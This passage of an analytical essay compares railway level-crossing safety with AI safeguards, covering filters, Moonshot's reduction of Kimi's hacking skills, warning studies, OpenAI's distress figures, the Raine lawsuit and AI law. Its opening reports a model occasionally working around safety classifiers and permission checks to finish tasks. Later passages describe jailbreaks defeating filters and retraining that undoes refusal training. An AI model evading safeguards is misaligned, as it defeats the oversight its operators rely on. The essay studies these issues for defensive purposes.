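Monitoring whole tasks can also reveal misbehaviour by the model. When Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1 before its release, monitoring showed that it occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, apparently to finish the user's task. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. So developers of AI agents can't assume that only users will try to get round a barrier.

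### Removing the hazard from the model

A developer can enforce a filter only on computers it controls. Developers of open-weight models publish the files that make up the model, so users can run it on their own machines without the filter. The published model keeps the effects of its refusal training, but users can undo them by retraining it.

The Chinese company Moonshot therefore tried to weaken the hacking ability itself. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it calls its most capable open-weight model of its size, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Moonshot had removed cybersecurity material from the training text and from the tasks the model practised by trial and error. The model scored 81% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures,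 according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report.

Comparing two versions of one model is a fair way to measure the effect of removing its hacking skills, which was small. The previous Kimi model scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The new model gained 48 points over that score and would have gained 57.5 without the removal, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the increase.

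Hacking ability is probably hard to remove because it depends heavily on ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A model that can find a bug to fix it has much of the skill needed to exploit it. Knowledge of how to make a particular weapon may be easier to separate from the rest of chemistry, but the Kimi result can't show that. Anyone with the model's files could also train it on the missing material.

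Removing a capability causes no false alarms, but everyone loses it, including people who would have used it to protect their own systems. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations check their software for flaws.

A company that runs its own model can both leave risky tasks out of training and filter requests. Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training and used a probe to flag suspicious requests for a further check, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Mythos 5.1 later did much better than Opus 5 on almost all of Anthropic's hacking tests. The two models differ in other ways, so the omitted training may explain only part of the gap.

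### Blocked attempts and prevented harm

A filter that blocks 95% of a set of test attacks doesn't necessarily prevent 95% of the harm, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker who tried 50 times would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can close an account after repeated blocks, but the block rate per attempt is still a poor measure of how many determined attackers fail.

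Testing a filter on single questions could also understate the protection it gives. Building a complicated weapon takes many steps, and an attacker may need good answers about all of them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues gave the example of an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting one at all ten steps of a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation doesn't apply if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, because the same method then works at every step.

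Some successful attacks do no harm. The Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's filters, but Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that all the models it tested could produce the one working demonstration of an attack. The bypass therefore gave an attacker nothing new, and blocking it prevents little harm if the attacker can use another model.

Scoring of test attacks is also imperfect. In the 2025 test, an automated grader compared each answer with a list of expected details, and some participants earned points with very long answers or with questions that had become nearly harmless. Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable, so an answer that gets past a filter can still be too poor to use. In one test, Claude's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74% to between 32% and 49% when testers used two methods of evading the filters.

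To measure harm directly, researchers would have to count the harms people suffered, as crossing researchers count collisions as well as violations. Attacks with chemical or biological weapons are far too rare to study this way, but fraud is common enough that a bank could turn on a scam filter for a random half of its customers and compare how much money each half lost.

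## The record of warnings and interventions in deployed AI services

Nobody collects reports of harm from AI products the way the Federal Railroad Administration collects reports of collisions. The closest substitutes are figures that companies release about their own users and evidence that families bring to court. The most detailed study of a warning in daily use comes from outside AI and covers a pornography website that warns people who have just searched for something illegal.

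### Warnings to people searching for abuse images

In February 2021 Pornhub began showing British users a warning when their search suggested an interest in child sexual abuse material. The warning says that such material is illegal and refers people to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service that the charity Lucy Faithfull Foundation runs for people worried about their own behaviour. In March 2022 the site added a chatbot called reThink, which also refers people to Stop It Now. It offers buttons and prewritten replies and doesn't use generative AI.

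Both are active devices, as the term is used for level crossings, because a search triggers them. The detector is a list of more than 28,000 banned terms in several languages, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, the charity that developed the chatbot.

To find out whether the chatbot added anything to the warning, Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, compared the same month in three years:

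| Month | What users saw | Share of searches that triggered a warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Warning only, with the chatbot switched off | 0.088% |

If the share had fallen steadily from 2021 to 2023, it would have been about 0.094% in July 2022. The actual share was about 15% lower, which is an estimate of the chatbot's extra effect. The estimate is rough because the site reworded the warning twice in the two months before it switched the chatbot off, and then left it off for only four weeks.

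The effect of the warning itself is unknown. Scanlan and colleagues had planned to examine searches from before February 2021, but the site's data began that July, almost five months after the warning was introduced. Morrissey could not have measured the effect of crossing lights either if the collision counts had begun only after the lights were installed. Searches for banned terms fell over the next two years, but this may be only because people learned that the site was no use for this purpose.

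The evaluation also covers repeat searches. Of the 2.18 million browsing sessions with at least one warning, almost 82% had only one, and Scanlan and colleagues took this as a sign that most people stopped. Their counts can also be used to work out how often people triggered another warning after each one:

| Warnings so far | Sessions that reached this number | Share that triggered another |
|---|---|---|
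| 1 | 2,178,513 | 18% |
| 2 | 394,420 | 29% |
| 3 | 115,014 | 40% |
| 4 | 46,379 | 43% |
| 5 | 20,132 | 52% |
| 6 | 10,407 | 54% |
| 7 | 5,626 | 61% |

Habituation may explain some of this rise. But people who searched by accident or were easily deterred would also drop out after a warning or two, leaving the determined ones. Sessions with seven warnings also involved far more use of the site, averaging 90 searches compared with 25 in sessions with one warning.

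The 82% is not strong evidence of deterrence because we don't know how many people would have searched again without a warning. The data include only sessions with a banned search, and someone who types a term once, out of curiosity or by mistake, may never type it again anyway. The crossings with blue signposts improved for a similar reason.

One person can also count as several sessions, because the site recognises a session by a cookie, a small file in the user's browser. Someone who gets a warning, opens a private window and tries again will appear as two sessions with one warning each, which makes the warning look more effective than it was.

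Scanlan and colleagues looked for better evidence in the timing of warnings, dividing each session's searches into four equal parts. In sessions with a single warning, the warning came most often in the first part. If warnings had no effect, they might be expected to fall equally often in each part. However, 37% of all warned sessions began with a banned search, which alone could put more than a quarter of the warnings in the first part, whether or not they deterred anyone.

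The site probably withheld search results as well as warning people, since some users complained to the chatbot that they weren't getting what they had searched for. If so, the measure was closer to a refusal with an explanation than to flashing lights, and some people may have stopped because the search returned nothing useful. Others may have gone to another website, as drivers go around a gate, but Scanlan and colleagues had no way to track this.

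Few people accepted the offer of help. The chatbot appeared nearly 2.8 million times, and users asked it for more information 1,656 times, or about once per 1,700 appearances. They clicked through to the Stop It Now website 490 times. The helpline identified 46 people who had probably come from the warning or the chatbot, though it may have missed others. Some wanted help to change their behaviour, some feared the police were coming, and some wanted technical support to remove the warning.

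The response weakened over time, most sharply after the first three months. Use of the chatbot also peaked at 10 p.m., when the helpline was closed, so anyone referred to the helpline at that hour would have found nobody there to answer.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

A list of banned words is a crude detector, but search queries can contain definite terms for it to match. Distress in a conversation is harder to recognise. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society put the numbers at about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

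These numbers depend on the detector. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations, and that its estimates may change as its methods improve. The 1.2 million probably includes some people who were in no danger, such as a novelist working on a scene, and leaves out people who only hinted at their distress.

In September 2025, OpenAI was starting to pass some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which it considered more consistent in applying safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It had also retrained ChatGPT's default model, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take a break during long sessions.

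The company then measured how often the model's replies fell short of its own guidelines:

| Subject | Fall in poor replies, live use | Replies that passed a hard test, before and after | Fall in poor replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 27%, then 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77%, then 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 80% | 50%, then 97% | 42% |

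All the figures point to an improvement, but its size depends on who did the grading and what they compared. On the hard test for psychosis and mania, the share of failed replies fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The clinicians found a reduction of only 39%, but they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, not the version it had just replaced. They also agreed with each other on what counted as a good reply in only 71% to 77% of cases.

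Another reason for caution is that OpenAI used the same guidelines to train the model and to score it. A high score shows that the model learned to follow them, but not that following them helps people.

OpenAI also gave the percentage reduction in live use without the starting rate. If 10% of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal intent got a poor reply each week before the changes, a 65% reduction would have lowered the number from 120,000 to 42,000. If the starting rate was 1%, the same reduction would have lowered it from 12,000 to 4,200.

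Poor replies resemble violations at a crossing more than collisions, because most do no lasting harm but a few might contribute to a death. OpenAI did not report whether fewer users hurt themselves or whether more called a hotline. It also did not report a control group that kept the old version. Since it made several changes within a few months, we can't tell which ones helped.

In an earlier post, *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it had sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was. It also acknowledged that the model's safety training could weaken over a long conversation. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that broke the company's rules. OpenAI published the post on the day two parents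 sued the company over the death of their son.

### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The *First Amended Complaint* in his parents' case gives the most detailed public account of what an AI company's detectors may have registered before a death. Its claims are allegations, not findings, and the family's lawyers at Edelson PC wrote them to persuade a court.

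According to the complaint, OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that the user was 16, yet the complaint alleges that OpenAI never stopped a conversation with him.

If these counts are right, a product that intervened only above 90% confidence would have done so 23 times in those months, compared with 181 times for a 50% threshold. But an image he sent on the last night scored 0% for self-harm risk, so no threshold applied to that image alone would have caught it. The lawyers argue that OpenAI could have looked at the pattern across whole conversations.

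They attribute the lack of intervention to OpenAI's written rules for its models. Guidelines from 2022 told ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, which told the model, on mental-health topics, to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, provide crisis resources where applicable, and not "change or quit the conversation". A revision in February 2025 kept that instruction and moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section that called for extra care.

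Edelson PC may go too far in presenting the change as the removal of a firm safeguard in order to keep users engaged. The 2022 rule, as quoted in the complaint, covered certain kinds of content and did not clearly cover every conversation with someone in distress. The instruction to stay in the conversation also appears among advice on listening sympathetically, so it may have been meant to avoid abandoning a person in crisis. Even so, under these rules a detector could register danger repeatedly while the model kept talking.

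The family's lawsuit seeks much stronger intervention, calling for OpenAI to verify users' ages, give parents control over minors' accounts and automatically end any conversation about methods of suicide or self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Ending a conversation would stop the model from giving harmful information, but it could also leave someone alone at a bad moment. Neither side has published data on which effect is larger.

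The lawyers also question how OpenAI tested the model. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it in conversations of several messages. If so, the earlier test left out longer conversations, where the safeguards were weaker.

### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

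In its November 2025 reply to the court, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The complaint alleges that ChatGPT often gave no warning.

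The two accounts could both be true. If each of the roughly 100 referrals followed a different flagged message, about a quarter of the 377 flagged messages would have led to a referral and the other three quarters would not. He may also have seen referrals so often that he stopped noticing them, but no public evidence establishes this.

According to the news report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, OpenAI also argued that the teenager's "failure to heed warnings", his attempts to get round the safeguards, and other people's failure to respond to his distress had contributed to the harm. American officials similarly blamed drivers for most crossing accidents. Even when such blame is accurate, a barrier might still have prevented the death. A hotline referral works only if the person acts on it, and someone in a suicidal crisis may be less able to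 do that than a driver is to obey a crossing signal.

OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and added in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. The full record may therefore eventually show how many flagged messages received a referral, a warning or neither.

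The Raine case has moved slowly. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raine case in the coordination proceeding. By August the new judge was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

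### Garcia and the newer lawsuits

In an earlier case, from 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after becoming emotionally attached to a chatbot, according to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025).

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reported that the judge allowed most of the family's claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that free-speech law protected the chatbot's output. At that stage, an American court assumes the facts in a complaint are true and considers whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling did not establish what caused the death. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so a jury is unlikely ever to decide that question.

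*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports further lawsuits against the company. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits, and a legal advocacy group filed four more on behalf of individuals. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, but also allege that some of its guardrails are easy to get round. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts may consider similar claims.

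Courts can also order an intervention before trial. In April 2026 a woman alleged that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot had reinforced his delusions about her. A warning would have done little for her, because he would have been the one reading it. OpenAI had already suspended his account when a judge ordered the company to keep it locked for about three weeks, until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

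Lawsuits have some of the strengths of the NTSB's accident investigations. Lawyers can obtain chat logs and internal rules that researchers never see, and both sides have a reason to find mistakes in the other's account. But lawsuits are a poor guide to how often harm happens. A case appears only if a family finds the conversations, suspects the chatbot and can get a lawyer, and conversations in which the referral worked don't lead to lawsuits.

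### Notices and interventions in law

Legislators can require companies to tell users something, or they can require the product to act. Recent laws do both, in very different proportions:

| Law | Notices | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | The chatbot is not human; minors also get reminders to take a break | Measures to prevent self-harm content and keep sexual material from minors |
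| New York's companion-chatbot law | The chatbot is not human, with repeated reminders | A procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to help |
| EU AI Act, disclosure duties | The user is dealing with AI; some content is artificial | None |
| EU ban on nudification apps | None | The products are illegal |

California's governor signed SB 243 in October 2025. The law covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must make clear that it is not human. At least every three hours, the company must by default remind users it knows to be minors that they are talking to AI and should take a break.

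These notices are similar to a crossbuck. The three-hour reminder runs on a timer, so a teenager gets the same one whether the subject is football or suicide. There is also little reason to think that the people in the court cases were harmed because they mistook the chatbot for a person.

Besides requiring notices, SB 243 bars companies from offering a companion chatbot unless they have a procedure for preventing it from producing suicide or self-harm content. The procedure must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. New York's law, in force since November 2025, similarly requires a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help.

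A referral is a triggered warning, and neither law requires the chatbot to end the conversation after giving one. By OpenAI's account, Adam Raine got more than 100 referrals, so a duty to refer might have changed little in his case. California's duty to prevent harmful content could have mattered more, depending on how well a company carried it out. Neither law sets a minimum share of distressed users that a detector must recognise, whereas an American crossing must give at least 20 seconds of warning.

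The EU's AI Act relies on notices for ordinary chatbots. Since August 2026, it has required companies to design these systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

The EU banned nudification apps, which make fake nude images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A warning would be nearly useless here, because the user wants the harmful result and the victim never sees it. The ban is too new for anyone to know how well it works. People may still be able to run such software on their own computers, so researchers would need to count victims as well as apps removed from app stores.

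### How AI records compare with crossing records

Morrissey could estimate the effect of crossing lights by matching two federal files, one of crossings and one of collisions. Nothing public about AI services comes close:

| | American level crossings | AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in place | National inventory of crossings and devices | Companies' own descriptions of some safeguards |
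| Dates of changes | Installation dates for many upgrades | Announcements of some changes |
| Exposure | Estimates of daily road vehicles and trains | Occasional figures for users or conversations |
| Harm | Railways must report every collision | News reports, lawsuits and a few narrow reporting duties |

AI companies could keep better records than the railways do. A highway authority may rely on a traffic count that is years old, while a chatbot company can count every conversation and record which version of a safeguard was running. OpenAI was able to estimate the share of its weekly users who showed signs of suicidal intent only because it holds such records, but researchers lack access to them.

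Even the companies that run chatbots can't easily see harm to users. A railway knows when and where a collision happened, but a chatbot company usually never finds out whether a user got better or worse after closing the chat. When a user dies, it may still be unclear from the chats whether the chatbot contributed.

ChatGPT has so many users that even a small effect on suicide could mean hundreds more or fewer deaths a year, and a handful of lawsuits would not reveal it. According to the Raine complaint, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, estimated in September 2025 that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and still died. The estimate was rough and does not mean that ChatGPT caused any of those deaths. But if the chatbot raised or lowered the number by 1%, the difference would be about 15 deaths a week, or 780 a year, nearly three times the number of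 people killed at American level crossings in 2024.

Nobody can calculate an incident rate from public incident databases, because they don't record how many people used a product safely. The AI Incident Database, the best known, relies mainly on news reports that people submit, and a similar monitor from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects news articles automatically. Their counts therefore rise when journalists take more interest in AI, even if the products become no more dangerous. Both are still useful for finding examples and noticing new kinds of failure.

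New reporting laws fill only part of the gap. California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, the same deadline railways have for reporting activation failures. But SB 53 mainly covers catastrophes and loss of control over a model, so a user's suicide after months of conversation would not normally have to be reported.

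The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes a person's death. The EU's main reporting duty applies to high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, but not to most ordinary chatbots. The rules for high-risk systems will take effect later than planned, in December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an article in The National Law Review. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the European Commission, but the AI Act doesn't require those reports to be public.

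From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service. This will be the first regular count that directly concerns users in distress. It is like counting how often the lights flash at a crossing. If a company reports 100,000 referrals one year and 50,000 the next, fewer of its users may have been in distress, or its detector may have missed more of them. To tell which, the state would also need to know how many people used the chatbot, how many distressed users the detector missed, and what happened to people after the referral.

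## Which parts of the crossing evidence carry over to AI

The argument from level crossings to AI products is short enough to set out in full:

1. Signs fail because they ask people to stay alert for a danger that rarely appears.
2. Devices that respond to the danger prevent more harm than signs do.
3. Devices that also obstruct people prevent more still.
4. People who use AI products are in the same position as drivers at a crossing.
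5. AI products should therefore rely on automated safeguards instead of warnings.

The conclusion also depends on an AI product recognising danger well enough that stopping people does more good than harm, a condition the list leaves out. AI developers can't take this for granted, as railway engineers nearly can.

### Testing the premises

Lack of vigilance explains only some of the collisions at signs. At Mendon, the layout of the road made it hard to stop and look. Other drivers see the train but misjudge its speed. A sign relies on people to do a task that may be too hard even when they are alert.

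AI disclaimers have the same weakness. A user can easily follow the advice to "check important info" when the answer is the date of a battle, but a patient asking a chatbot about mixing two medicines may have no good way to check. Clickable sources make checking easier, much as cutting down trees beside the track makes it easier to see a train, and they reduced reliance on wrong answers in the experiment described earlier.

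AI errors are far more common than trains at a typical crossing marked by signs. But AI users can still become overconfident, because they may never find out that an answer they believed was wrong, whereas a driver who nearly hits a train knows it.

Lights prevent some of the collisions that signs don't, probably between 25% and 65%, but only if drivers notice the lights. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB, 2024) reviewed six collisions in which drivers of heavy vehicles had not noticed working lights. In five of them, the road curved to the right on the approach. Six cases are too few to establish how much a bend adds to the risk, but the investigators also found that the methods for calculating safe stopping distances did not allow for how likely drivers were to detect the lights.

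Users can also fail to act on triggered warnings in AI products. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension that uses a second AI model to check each chatbot reply for 14 kinds of problem, such as flattery or unjustified certainty. If it finds one, a small label appears under the reply, and the user can click or ignore the label. After two weeks, nearly all of the 45 participants reported being more aware of possible harms, but the researchers did not necessarily see a change in their behaviour. The label doesn't interrupt users, so it resembles the small browser warning that worked no better than no warning. A study of 45 people could also miss a modest change.

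Gates reduce collisions further, though this may be partly because they are easier to see than lights. But they protect only the route they block. Some drivers go round them, and at Fox River Grove the school bus was already past the gate. People with enough time have found similar gaps in AI filters.

The comparison between AI users and drivers works best for people who want to avoid the harm but might overlook it. It can also apply to AI agents. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) tested agents that use "skills", packages of instructions from other people that can hide harmful steps. The researchers wrote a guard skill containing safety advice. It gave only limited protection when agents had to choose whether to open it, because they had to recognise a risk before looking for the advice. Loading the guard before every task worked much better, but the agents then wrongly rejected 22.5% of harmless skills,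 up from 1.9%. The guard was still only advice, and the researchers recommend adding controls on what an agent can execute.

### Detecting danger, and the cost of a mistake

Dangerous requests are harder to detect than trains. A crossing can detect a train because it electrically connects the two rails, regardless of anyone's intent. But a nurse, a novelist and a poisoner might all send an AI system the same request. A better classifier can't fully solve this, because the difference between them may not be in the message.

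A track circuit built decades ago still detects trains, but AI guardrails can become outdated. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the ways people use AI change quickly, so guardrails can end up letting harmful behaviour through or restricting legitimate use. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) counts both errors among the drawbacks of guardrails, along with slower and less useful answers.

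Mistakes matter more in AI because a gate that falls without a train costs each driver perhaps a minute, while a wrongful refusal may deny someone help. Suppose a filter flags a request that has a probability p of being dangerous. Let H be the harm that a correct block prevents and B the harm that a wrongful block causes. Blocking does more good than harm if

p × H > (1 − p) × B, or p > B ÷ (B + H)

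At a crossing, failing to stop a driver when a train is coming could cause a death (H), while stopping one needlessly causes a minute's delay (B). It therefore makes sense to stop everyone even if most warnings are false. Likewise, it makes sense to refuse requests for help with a nerve agent even if most are harmless. But if a worried parent asks about an accidental overdose, refusing could do as much harm as answering a malicious user. If B equals H, blocking makes sense only if the request is more likely than not to be dangerous.

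Blocking also prevents less harm if people can get the same help elsewhere. A driver who turns away from a closed gate will meet the same railway at the next crossing, but a blocked AI user can switch to an open-weight model with no filter. If a share d of dangerous users do this successfully, the condition becomes

p > B ÷ (B + (1 − d) × H)

The table gives the lowest probability of danger at which blocking is worthwhile:

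| Harm a correct block prevents, compared with the harm of a wrongful one | No one succeeds elsewhere | Half do | Nine in ten do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 10 times as great | 9% | 17% | 50% |
| 1,000 times as great | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |

Switching therefore weakens the case for blocking moderately harmful requests much more than the case for blocking catastrophic ones. The formula leaves out that harmless users can switch too, so a wrongful block does them less harm. Nobody has measured d, but it is probably high for a skilled hacker, since capable open-weight models exist, and low for someone who didn't notice an error and has no reason to look for another model.

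Authorities have to pay for lights and gates at every crossing, which is a large part of why quiet roads kept their signs. An AI company can develop a filter once and apply it to every conversation, so it has less excuse to rely on a disclaimer. But at that scale, even a low error rate produces many mistakes. A filter that wrongly refused 0.05% of 100 million daily exchanges would make 50,000 wrongful refusals a day.

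### The hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers have a general rule for choosing between warnings and barriers, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Hierarchy of Controls* gives the workplace version. Employers should first try to eliminate a hazard, then substitute something safer, then use engineering controls such as barriers and ventilation, then turn to training and other working practices, and finally use protective equipment. The earlier measures generally work better because they depend less on what workers do.

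Ziosi and colleagues apply a similar hierarchy from an international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, to the most advanced AI models. It has three steps:

| Step | Level crossing | AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Bridge | Dangerous knowledge left out of training |
| Guards and protective devices | Gate | Filter that withholds an answer |
| Information for use | Crossbuck or flashing lights | Disclaimer or triggered warning |

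The crossing data support this hierarchy but expose a weakness in it. Lights don't block the road, so they seem to belong at the lowest level with the crossbuck, yet replacing a crossbuck with lights prevents many collisions. A company that looked only at the hierarchy might give up on warnings altogether, even though a better-timed warning could have prevented much of the harm.

Eliminating the hazard, the top step, is also less dependable in AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that it may not be possible in such complex systems. Ziosi and colleagues cite early evidence that filtering the training data can keep complex scientific knowledge out of a model but does not reliably remove simpler tendencies, such as abusive language. Other methods try to remove knowledge after training, but attackers can often recover it, whereas a crossing replaced by a bridge stays removed.

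The CDC adds that the best engineering controls do not make the work harder. A filter that repeatedly interrupts a biology teacher does not meet that standard, even if it stops every attacker.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against defining AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, because the definition would exclude some work on preventing harm from AI. This objection doesn't rule out using the hierarchy to choose safeguards for a chatbot.

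### Warnings and safer designs in product-liability law

American courts have considered when a warning is enough. Roberto Martinez, a mechanic in Texas, was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel. A colourful label on the tyre warned against this mismatch and against leaning over the tyre while inflating it. Martinez thought the wheel was 16 inches, leaned over, and was injured when the tyre exploded.

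In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold an award against a tyre manufacturer. Competitors had used a stronger wire in the edge of their tyres since the early 1980s, and one of the manufacturer's engineers testified that a tyre with this wire would not have exploded.

The majority followed the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. An older version let sellers assume that people would read and heed a warning. The new one requires a safer design, if a reasonable one exists, instead of a warning that would leave a significant risk, because users may not see the warning, may be inattentive or may lack the motivation to follow it. If no reasonable safer design exists, an adequate warning is normally enough.

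The four dissenting judges accepted this rule but thought the label had left no significant risk. Martinez had seen it and knew not to lean over a tyre, and only one other person had claimed an injury involving a labelled tyre. That count has the same flaw as collision totals without traffic figures, because it leaves out how many mechanics had tried the mismatch with a labelled tyre. The dissenters also objected that careful customers would pay higher prices to compensate careless ones. AI filters raise a similar fairness problem, since people with harmless questions get refusals meant for others.

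Legal scholars have begun to apply the rule to AI. A common test, described in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), requires the injured person to show that a safer, practical and affordable design was available. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies this test to a Cruise self-driving car that tried to continue driving after a collision. Two other companies had published designs in which the car makes a safe stop, and the article treats these as evidence that Cruise's design was defective.

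A competitor's filter might serve the same purpose in a case about a chatbot. But the Restatement rejects an alternative that introduces equal or greater dangers, so the company could argue that the filter would cut off more people in distress than it protected. No published data would settle this. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that fault is hard to identify when harm comes through an opaque algorithm.

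The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). Genorma's *Reinforced role of European standards* reports that, under the directive, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. However, the directive does not count information as a product, so lawyers may dispute whether it covers a chatbot's harmful answer. It also exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could include some of the models that users switch to when they are blocked.

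Legal rules like these decide who pays for an injury. They assume that people often ignore warnings, so they can't count as separate evidence that people do. Warning claims also have a poor reputation among experts. Twerski and Henderson, who helped write the Restatement, called failure to warn "a doctrine in distress" and complained that weak claims reached juries. After an accident, it is easy to say that a better label would have prevented it.

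### Risk compensation

Safeguards can also make people less careful, which engineers call risk compensation. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) recounts the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that seatbelt laws were associated with more aggressive driving, which offset part of the benefit. The psychologist Gerald Wilde later proposed that people have a target level of risk and take more chances when something makes them safer.

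Drivers may compensate for risk in a similar way at crossings. Ward and Wilde (1996), in *Driver approach behaviour at an unprotected railway crossing*, noted that research had not consistently linked a poor view of the track with a crossing's accident history. This could be because drivers slow down where they can't see far, though differences in traffic could also hide a link. Compensation doesn't cancel the benefit of lights and gates, because the collision counts already include the effects of any carelessness that lights and gates cause.

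The effect does not always occur. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a 2000 review by Hedlund, who concluded that it depends on whether people notice the safety measure, how effective they think it is, whether they have a reason to change their behaviour and how much control they have. A chatbot that visibly checks its own answers could meet all four conditions. People would notice its checks, might trust them, would save time by skipping their own and could do so whenever they liked.

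A weak error detector can be worse than none if users trust it so much that they stop checking the AI's output altogether. They would then miss more errors only if the detector catches a smaller share than they caught themselves. For example, if users catch 30 of every 100 errors, they miss 70. A detector that catches 80 would reduce the number missed to 20, even if nobody checked. But if careful users catch 50 and the detector catches 20, the number missed could rise from 50 to 80.

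Companies can also respond to safeguards by taking more risk. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against judging AI safety by a model's properties alone, partly because safety technology can encourage riskier use. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, compares safeguards to the chalk that helps a climber grip the rock. The chalk makes each move safer but lets the climber go higher, where a fall is worse. Anthropic's defence of its broad biology filters fits this pattern, since the company said the alternative was to delay the whole model. An estimate of the filters' benefit should therefore include any risk from releasing a stronger model sooner, though this doesn't make the filters a mistake.

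### Overriding competent adults

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considered a case much like a level crossing. If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill thought that anyone may seize him and turn him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the danger is uncertain, Mill thought that only he can judge whether crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn him and let him decide. Mill made exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

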